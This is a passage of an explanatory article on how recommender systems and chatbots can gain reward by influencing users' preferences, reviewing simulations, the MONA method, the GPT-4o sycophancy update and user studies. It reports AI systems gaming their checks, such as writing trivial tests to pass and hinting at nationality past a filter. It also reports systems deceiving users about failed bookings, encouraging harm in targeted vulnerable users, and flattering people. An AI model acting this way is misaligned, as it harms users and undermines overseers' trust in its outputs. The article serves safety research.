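The published argument covers only policies that ignore how much time is left. Its conclusion still holds for an agent that takes the remaining time into account, because such an agent can do only a little better, by a bounded amount. The gain is bounded because any long run through a finite deterministic model mostly repeats the same loops.

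A simple formula shows how long the horizon must be when the change takes one step. If the change costs C and then earns g more at every later step, it pays when

$$(H-1)\,g>C$$

Converting Bob costs 110, the difference between 10 and −100, and then gains 90 per step, so it pays from three steps on. A stronger objection delays his conversion but cannot prevent it. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, since he returns to his natural state when the agent stops, but the arithmetic is the same.)

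Many agents discount the future instead of stopping at a fixed horizon. They multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. The later gains then total gγ/(1 − γ), which exceeds Bob's 110 when γ is above 0.55. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, they total 8,910. At the usual settings, discounting can therefore protect only someone whose objection is very strong.

The theorem is conditional, so it does not show that any real recommender could get more reward from users whose preferences it had changed. The gain also compares a person's ratings from before and after the change, which may not share a scale. This doubt does not affect what the agent will do, because the agent maximises the numbers it receives.

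### Three effects of a longer horizon

The theorem might suggest keeping horizons short, as David Krueger and colleagues recommended in 2020. Other researchers found examples in which an agent has an influence incentive even with a one-step horizon. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, Minmin Chen suggested that lengthening the horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

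A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a difficult idea and wearing down their resistance both take many steps. An agent that trains in five-step episodes cannot carry out a strategy that needs ten steps, so it cannot discover that the strategy works. An agent with a longer horizon can still use any influence that fits into five steps.

A longer horizon also gives an agent's influence time to increase its reward, as it did with Bob. The same effect appears in a more benign setting in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), which models how recommendations affect users' trust. For users who were less sensitive to recommendations and to changes in trust, a short-horizon policy tended not to recommend anything, while policies trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon recommended often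 and earned noticeably more reward, as the model defines it. For the most sensitive users, the two approaches performed about equally well.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent with a longer horizon can take into account the reward it loses later by influencing the person. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user rates news 10 and clickbait 12, but becomes disillusioned after seeing clickbait and then rates news 5 and clickbait 0. An agent with a horizon of one step shows the trusting user clickbait. With two steps, starting with clickbait yields at most 12 + 5 = 17, whereas news followed by clickbait yields 10 + 12 = 22, so the agent starts with news.

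A longer horizon does not remove the reason to show clickbait at the end, when no later steps remain in which the lost trust could reduce the agent's reward. Whether this matters depends on what "horizon" means in a given system. If each episode really ends after H steps, the agent finishes with clickbait. If the system runs indefinitely and makes a new H-step plan at every step, the agent never reaches the end of a plan, so with any H above 1 it always shows news.

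According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test of the idea succeeded. They warn that lengthening the horizon could also create other incentives. Getting a user addicted takes longer than getting one click, so an agent with a short horizon cannot learn to do it, but an agent with a longer one might learn that it increases its reward. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore cause compulsive use. This scenario is hypothetical, and the paper leaves open whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

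Users also differ in how far they look ahead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that benefits from long engagement and a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but whose impulses determine how long the engagement lasts. It examines how much foresight such a user needs to align the algorithm with their own interests. Someone who cares little about next month's recommendations has little reason to skip a tempting item today, even if watching it leads to more of the same.

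### An incentive that comes and goes

The three effects can occur together, so an incentive to influence the person can appear as the horizon grows and disappear as it grows further. Carroll and colleagues give an example. The agent chooses once, at the start, between always doing nothing and always influencing the person. Influence takes two steps to change the person's cognitive state. The original self rates inaction 1 and influence −10. The new self rates influence 11 − s, where s is the number of steps already taken.

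Inaction earns H in total. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, followed by 9, 8, 7 and so on. For horizons of two steps or more, its total is

$$-20+\sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t)\ =\ -\tfrac12H^2+\tfrac{23}{2}H-41$$

| Horizon H | Total from influence | Total from inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Impossible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Possible, not worthwhile |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Possible, not worthwhile |
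| 6 | 10 | 6 | Optimal |
| 11 | 25 | 11 | Optimal |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Optimal |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Possible, not worthwhile |

At H = 1, the agent can take the influence action, but the person does not change in time. From 2 to 5 steps, the agent could change the person but would lose by it. Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, and from 16 steps on the fading enthusiasm makes it a bad choice again. (A summary table in the paper prints the reward as 10 − s. That version would make influence strictly better only from 7 to 12 steps, with ties at 6 and 13.)

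A developer who tested this agent at horizons of 4 and 20 would find no influence incentive at either and might assume there was none in between. The paper also gives an admittedly contrived example in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but never at an even one.

Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to follow a simpler pattern as the horizon grows: impossible at first, then possible but not worthwhile, and finally optimal at all longer horizons. Their list of such patterns wrongly describes Bob's conversion as optimal at every horizon. By their own numbers, inaction yields 10 over one step, compared with −100 for conversion, and 20 over two steps, compared with 0. Elsewhere, they correctly say that nudging Diana, whose ratings and transitions are identical to Bob's, becomes optimal at three steps.

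### Short horizons that are long in effect

Most deployed recommenders predict how well each candidate item would do and show the one with the highest prediction, without planning later steps. Their effective horizon can still be longer than one step, because the predicted result may take much longer to arrive. YouTube's 2016 system, for example, optimized for watch time over a whole session.

Suppose a recommender serves many people like Bob in sessions of three steps and measures success by the total of their real-time ratings. At first, it leaves everyone alone except in rare random tests, when it shows someone a conspiracy theory. Some users already believe such theories when they arrive. The developers fit a predictor to the log, switch to showing whatever the predictor scores highest, collect a new log and fit the predictor again. The table gives the predicted session totals at the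 first step.

| Log comes from a system that | Influence a sceptic | Leave a sceptic alone | Influence a believer | Leave a believer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | −190 | 30 | 10 | −80 |
| Leaves sceptics alone and influences believers | 100 | 30 | 300 | −80 |

The first predictor gives converting a sceptic a very low value, because converts in the log were never shown the material they had come to like. It does favour showing believers more of what they want, so the recommender starts to do that. Conversion then becomes valuable, since a new convert now gets two steps of welcome material. The second predictor reflects this, and the recommender begins to convert sceptics at the start of each session. It does so without planning ahead, since it only compares predictions for the item it is about to show.

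Reinforcement learning researchers call this cycle *policy improvement*. The fitted predictor estimates how well each action turns out under the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest prediction produces a better policy. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as full long-horizon reinforcement learning. They had heard that some practitioners knew this, but had found no published proof. They suggest treating the longest period that a recommender's metrics cover as the recommender's effective horizon.

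Real systems only partly meet the conditions this result depends on. Predictions of long-term results are often poor, users and content change between rounds, and platforms filter and reorder items to add variety. The logs must also include enough examples of influence, because a predictor cannot learn the value of something the system never tried. Nobody has measured how much these factors weaken the effect.

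The measure also identifies systems whose horizon really is short. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that learns only from the immediate results of each request and does not explicitly account for later engagement or retention. Retraining alone does not add those later results to its objective. The paper names longer horizons as a natural extension, but they would require records of whole interaction sequences and methods for estimating future value, and would make the system more sensitive to confounding and changing conditions.

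### Short planning with far-sighted approval

An agent with a truly short horizon will not recommend a dull exercise today to ease back pain next month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep such foresight without letting the agent plan for later reward. At each step, the agent maximises only

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. A physiotherapist could approve of the exercise although the patient dislikes it. The agent then learns far-sighted behaviour only if the overseer can see the point of it.

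The paper proves that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive, in the causal sense used by Everitt and colleagues, to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the later ones too. A MONA agent that worked for Bob would gain nothing from the approval he might give after his conversion.

Its experiments concern tampering with tests and sensors rather than with people. In the one closest to Bob's case, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write valid but trivial tests, which lowered the standard by which it was later judged, as the agent that converts Bob does. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version earned less reward and wrote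 better code.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and score twice. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. When the overseer's judgements were noisy, the agent could not complete the task with a very short horizon, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without tampering.

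The method fails if approval depends on what happens later. In a loan-approval task, a language model had to rewrite applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them. The researchers tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used these hints in its decisions. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but the outcome-based score had brought later consequences back into its reward, much as a whole-session metric does for a recommender.

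Approval must therefore come from someone's judgement in advance, and a practical system would probably have to learn to imitate that judgement. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the grid world. In the original reference results, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5 per cent of runs, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never tampered either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned enough to tamper or to do the task.

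Even with perfect foresight, MONA does not prevent influence that increases reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that tell users what they already believe. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. If the overseer is the user, as with most personal assistants, the agent has an incentive to influence the person whose preferences the designers wanted to protect.

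## What current training methods reward, and what has been observed

Developers rarely choose one of these eight objectives on purpose. When they decide whose clicks, ratings or comparisons to collect, and when, they also decide which of a person's changing preferences will be used to evaluate the system. Carroll and colleagues identify the objective that each common training method most resembles.

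That comparison shows what a system could gain from if it optimised well, but experiments are needed to show what systems and people do. The experiments address three separate claims: that a system gained reward by influencing people, that people's answers changed, and that their preferences changed. A chatbot can earn good ratings by flattering its users without changing what they want, and a changed survey answer need not reflect a changed preference.

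### Which objective each method resembles

| Training method | When the person judges | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | At each step | Real-time |
| Chatbot trained on the total of ratings given after every reply | At each reply | Real-time |
| Chatbot trained on one rating of a whole conversation | At the end | Final |
| RLHF on finished answers, counting each piece of a word as a step | After reading the answer | Final |
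| RLHF on finished answers, counting each answer as a step | After each answer, with no regard to later ones | Myopic |
| Recommender that shows the item with the best predicted immediate response | At each step, with no regard to later ones | Myopic |
| Chatbot trained over long conversations against a reward model fitted beforehand | Before the conversations begin | Initial |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning usually learns from logs of past use, or from simulated users fitted to those logs. Either way, each click reflects the person's preferences at the time they clicked. A system that maximises total clicks therefore comes close to maximising real-time reward, the objective under which an agent converts Bob.

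RLHF appears twice because the same training run can be divided into steps in two ways. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the annotator judges the run only after reading the whole answer, which may have persuaded them by then. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF can teach a model to flatter, to sound authoritative or to hide information. If the whole answer is one step, the training looks myopic, because the model gets no credit for its effect on later turns. Both descriptions imply that ordinary RLHF doesn't reward a model for changing someone over several weeks, but in the token-level description the model can still gain by persuading its reader within a single answer.

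Training over long conversations would remove that limit. Suppose a developer interviews a user about what they want from a therapy chatbot, fits a reward model to the answers, and trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by that model. The model would score each whole conversation by the preferences the user had at the interview, which carries initial reward's risks of reward lock-in and the writer's curse. If the developer instead collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and trained on the total, the objective would be close to real-time reward. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice.

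### What the mapping assumes

The mapping depends on three assumptions, similar to those needed to learn cognitive states from data pooled across many people. First, the system's information must reveal the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback. Second, people in the same state must respond to events in the same way. Third, training must use an accurate reward function and cover the situations and cognitive states from which the system will start in use. A recommender with years of someone's clicks may come close to meeting the first assumption, but when a paid annotator compares two answers to a stranger's question, the text contains no information about the annotator's state.

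When these assumptions fail, the reward model combines ratings from different people, and from the same person at different times, that cannot be distinguished in its data. Carroll and colleagues treat this combination as a form of privileged reward in which the privileged preferences may not match those of any real person at any time.

Suppose a developer collects ratings from many people like Bob, some sceptics and some already believers, and the reward model averages their ratings because it cannot distinguish the two groups. If a share p of the ratings comes from believers, the model scores doing nothing at 10(1 − p) − 100p and influence at −100(1 − p) + 100p. Influence scores higher once p exceeds 11/31, or about 35 per cent. The agent would then show conspiracy theories to everyone, including the sceptical majority, and each convert would add a believer to the next round of ratings.

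Carroll and colleagues conclude that without the assumptions, training would almost certainly still reward influence, but in ways that are much harder to analyse. They also conclude that their mapping is probably a favourable reading of current methods. The example supports their claim that the effects are unpredictable better than their claim that influence would almost certainly be rewarded, because a blend with fewer believers would reward leaving everyone alone. The blend may also have some structure. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF that pools different people's preferences amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals the voters rank below it.

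The mapping also does not specify whom the system has an incentive to influence. When paid annotators supply the feedback, the reward comes from them, not from the system's eventual users. A tactic that works on annotators may also work on users, but training does not reward the system for using it on them.

### Simulated recommenders

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. The mapping of methods to objectives concerns only which incentives are present.

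David Krueger and colleagues tested when a hidden incentive starts to affect an agent's behavior. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way for immediate reward almost never did.

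The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but this process selected learners that were already benefiting from their earlier cooperation. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore the future. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so the method credited the present action with a reward that the previous one had earned. Developers who try to train a myopic system may therefore fail to produce one.

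Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time; below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. The simulation shows that a change in the training procedure can make a recommender exploit its effect on users' interests. It is not evidence that news changes people's interests, because the team built that effect into the simulation.

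*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user starts with a fixed chance of clicking on each source. The recommender can change these chances by showing left-wing or right-wing users articles from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent.

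Q-learning found a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the run, the recommender identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them the other side's articles, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it showed them their own side's articles, which they then clicked on. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with types of users that were not included in training.

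A crude alternative did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to whichever source had earned the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarising strategy although a safer one offered similar reward. But it also means that the recommender gained little by polarising people deliberately, and a developer who noticed could have given up the strategy at almost no cost. (The alternative polarised users a little too, since about a third of its random choices came from the opposing side.)

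In simulations like these, including the 2022 study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the simulated users' preferences are numbers in a program, so researchers can directly observe that they change. Researchers can only infer real people's preferences from their answers and behaviour.

### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the question in chatbots rather than toy recommenders. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations of one or two turns, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones before the next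 round. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only separate good and bad examples, the same kind of data companies get from user ratings.

The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and likes being supported | To encourage it |
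| Booking | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

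In every setting, the chatbot gained reward by behaving badly, but it rarely did so by changing what the user wanted. The therapy and politics users already held the wishes or opinions that the chatbot learned to support. The chatbot deceived the booking users about a fact or discouraged them from a trip they had planned. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot pushed an undecided person into an act that then made them rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. All the users were language models told how to react, so the experiment is evidence about what training teaches a chatbot, not about how people respond to one.

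Few real people seeking therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave harmful encouragement low ratings, and only a vulnerable minority, as small as 2 per cent, rewarded it. Background at the start of each conversation implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart even when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the others.

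This targeting works because the conversation contains information about who is giving the feedback, as assumed in the mapping of methods to objectives. A model usually has no information about the particular paid annotator who will judge it, so training can only reinforce tricks that work on annotators in general. An assistant that remembers its users has much more information about them.

Such behaviour can easily go unnoticed in average test scores. Even when all users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model often scored about the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, its scores matched the original model's.

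One of the two remedies the team tried was mixing examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Its scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to ask whether the user really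 wanted to go to New York in such weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

These experiments do not settle whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps.

### Real annotators and a commercial reward model

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested a related effect with real people and found that RLHF can teach a language model to mislead annotators about whether its answers to factual and programming questions are correct. Williams and colleagues regard this as support for their results, and it does show that the problem also occurs with human raters. But the study concerns people's beliefs about an answer, and the stakes were lower.

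A later experiment found a weaker effect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used a language model to write 360 conversations likely to draw out disempowering answers, such as a verdict on a moral question that the user could have worked through themselves. For each conversation, they sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger subsets.

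The share of disempowering answers changed little as the preference model had more answers to choose from. If the model favoured such answers, their share should have risen. This reward model therefore largely lacked the incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulated users, though it did not discourage disempowering answers either. Selecting among existing answers is a weaker test than training, because a model in training can find new ways to raise its score.

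### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave ChatGPT users' ratings more weight. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

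The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also worsened the effects of sycophancy, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory had this effect broadly.

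OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that ratings from real users can shift a deployed model towards pleasing them, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. It does not show that anyone's preferences changed, because the model could get a thumbs-up without changing what users wanted, as the therapy chatbot did. OpenAI did not report whether users wanted anything different after those few days.

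In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the same update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but as with clickbait, the longer horizon could create other incentives to influence them.

### What users rate highly in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The models looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over to Claude their moral judgements or personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or valued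 beforehand.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort someone's picture of reality, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. These figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

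Signs that the harm had actually occurred were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way they seemed to regret, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in that week's data in which someone had clearly taken on a value judgement at odds with their own values, the outcome they measured that is closest to an unwanted change of preferences. However, such a change is hard to detect from a single transcript, because people may not notice that their values have shifted, and those who do may not tell the chatbot.

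To find out whether users like such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings without correction might therefore reward the behaviour. But the comparison is between different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People looking for agreement may also rate more generously.

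Once harm had occurred, users who showed signs of having acted against their values, or of having adopted judgements that were not their own, gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more. Most of them still held those beliefs, so they thought the assistant had been right. Influenced Bob would rate his agent highly for the same reason. Developers can use final ratings to detect influence that people come to regret, but those ratings count in favour of influence that people never recognise.

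In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

### Randomised trials of a companion-like assistant

A randomised trial can show whether an assistant caused a change, which transcripts cannot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding to or subtracting from its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in a continuing relationship, while the coldest were formal and avoided such a relationship. The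 researchers randomised which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions expressed more desire for future AI companionship than those who had talked to the colder ones, by 5.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. People who had discussed personal matters scored 7.5 points higher than those who had discussed politics. Neither difference was significant among another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later.

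Meanwhile, the gap between how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank from 11 points in the first session, in favour of the warm versions, to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern, and the researchers estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

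The trial shows that the assistant's manner changed people's answers, but it is less clear that it changed their preferences. The question was about intentions, and some participants may have just learned what talking to a friendly chatbot is like. The 5.8 points are also a difference between two groups, so part of it may come from the cold versions putting people off. To check behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44 per cent overall did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but on average the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly.

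Users did not find warm versions of the model more helpful than cold ones, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Letting the model remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The researchers set the model's warmth themselves, so no system in this trial gained reward from influencing anyone. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. A model trained on such ratings could become warmer, and its warmth could then increase people's wish for more of it. The trial supports the claim that warmth increases this wish, but the claim that training could make a model warmer is an inference from the ratings people gave in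 early sessions.

### Field experiments on recommenders

Experiments on recommenders have found smaller effects on what people think. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' usual ranking to a newest-first feed for three months. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant had only limited effects on their policy opinions.

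These results are evidence against the idea that recommenders easily change people's politics, as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. They are weaker evidence about tastes and habits, which may be easier for a recommender to change than political opinions. The ranking did strongly affect how long people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but the newest-first feed may have served the same tastes less well. The video experiments were short. The feed experiment lasted longer, but its participants had already used ranked feeds, and three months without one may not undo any effects of that earlier use.

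## How an out-of-date assistant can hold values in place

An assistant can influence someone without gaining any reward from it. Suppose Alice has begun to care less about her career and more about her family, but her assistant's record still lists work as her top priority. The assistant suggests evening courses and praises her long hours, and each conversation draws her slightly back towards her old priorities. An agent that optimises initial reward locks in people's initial preferences because doing so raises its score. Alice's assistant has no such incentive and influences her this way only because its record is out of date.

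Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), at Google DeepMind, modelled this effect mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Kanwal and Tran were concerned with how one user's preferences develop. The model extends this concern to a society in which everyone has a personal assistant.

### One user and one assistant

Let x be what the user values, m the assistant's record of it, and E the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. In the full model each is a point in a space with many dimensions, but one number each is enough to show the mechanism. They change at these rates per step:

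$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha(m-x)+w(E-x)\qquad\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\lambda(x-m)$$

- α is the strength of the assistant's pull, the fraction of the distance to the record that its conversation moves the user in one step.
- λ is the assistant's learning rate, the fraction of the distance to the user that its record makes up in one step.
- w is the user's own learning rate, which sets how fast experience moves them towards E.
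- v is the environmental drift, the speed at which E itself moves.

The paper calls α "alignment strength" but acknowledges that this use of the term may not be standard. α measures how much the assistant influences the user. The assistant carries out requests faithfully at any value of α.

If E keeps moving in one direction at speed v, then x and m eventually move at v too, each some distance behind. The second equation becomes λ(x − m) = v, so the record trails the user by v/λ, the same lag as for a passive estimator. Putting this into the first equation gives w(E − x) = v + αv/λ, and therefore

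$$E-x=\frac{(\alpha+\lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Even without the pull, the user trails E by v/w, because people take time to adapt. The pull multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ. With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the lag is 0.04 without the pull and 0.08 with α = 0.1. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly (λ = 0.01), the lag is 0.44. The lag beyond 0.04 counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the user would have changed differently if the assistant had done nothing.

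These figures depend on circumstances changing steadily in one direction. In the simulations, E takes steps of length 0.002 in random directions, and many of them cancel out. Leaving aside social ties and random variation in people's values, the typical lag is about 0.0064 without the pull and 0.0085 with it, so the pull increases the lag by about a third instead of doubling it. The steady-drift result is not a lower bound for drift of this kind, although Tomašev and colleagues treat it as one. The mechanism matters most for long trends, such as an ageing population or a person's gradual shift from career to family.

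### Why the user gets no warning

| Strength of pull α | User behind E | Record behind user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

As the pull grows, the user and the record fall behind E together, so the gap between them stays at v/λ. This gap follows from the second equation alone, so it is the same for any kind of influence, as long as the user ends up moving at the same speed as E. To Alice, her assistant seems to understand her as well as ever. She might still notice the lag by comparing herself with friends who have no assistant, but everyone in the model has one.

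Tomašev and colleagues assume that people judge an assistant by this gap. The chance that someone uses it is exp(−γ(x − m)²), where γ is 5 by default. This chance is 99.8 per cent in every row of the table. They call this a "trust trap" because people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both lose touch with their circumstances.

The model represents sycophancy as an index s between 0 and 1, which hides part of the gap between assistant and user by multiplying γ by 1 − s. At the default settings, the gap is almost zero. A very slow assistant, with λ = 0.005, trails its user by 0.4, and the chance of use falls to 45 per cent. Setting s to 0.9 raises that chance to 92 per cent.

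However, the chance of use affects only how well the user does, through the tasks they delegate to an assistant that works from an old record. It doesn't change the pull, so the assistant influences someone who has nearly abandoned it as strongly as someone who talks to it all day. Multiplying α by the chance of use would be more realistic. With α = 0.1, the user of the slow assistant would then lag by 0.40 instead of 0.84, and a sycophancy index of 0.9 would raise the lag to 0.78. Sycophancy would therefore matter more than in the published version.

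Agreeableness can also work against the mechanism. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of real users' conversations, in which context from past interactions made four of five models more agreeable. An assistant that agrees with whatever Alice said this morning behaves like one with a high λ and hardly holds her back. An agreeable assistant holds her back only if it flatters Alice as she appears in its record.

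### Sudden changes

By default, the simulations have 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in a space of 60 dimensions, with 40 shared by the whole society and 20 specific to local groups. Utility falls as the user's values, or the record the assistant acts on, get further from E. To test resilience, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly moved the shared part of E by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a stronger pull, and the time rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Assistants that learned faster avoided much of the delay.

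The two equations produce the same pattern for a single user. With w = 0.05, these are the numbers of steps needed to close 90 per cent of the distance after one sudden change:

| | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
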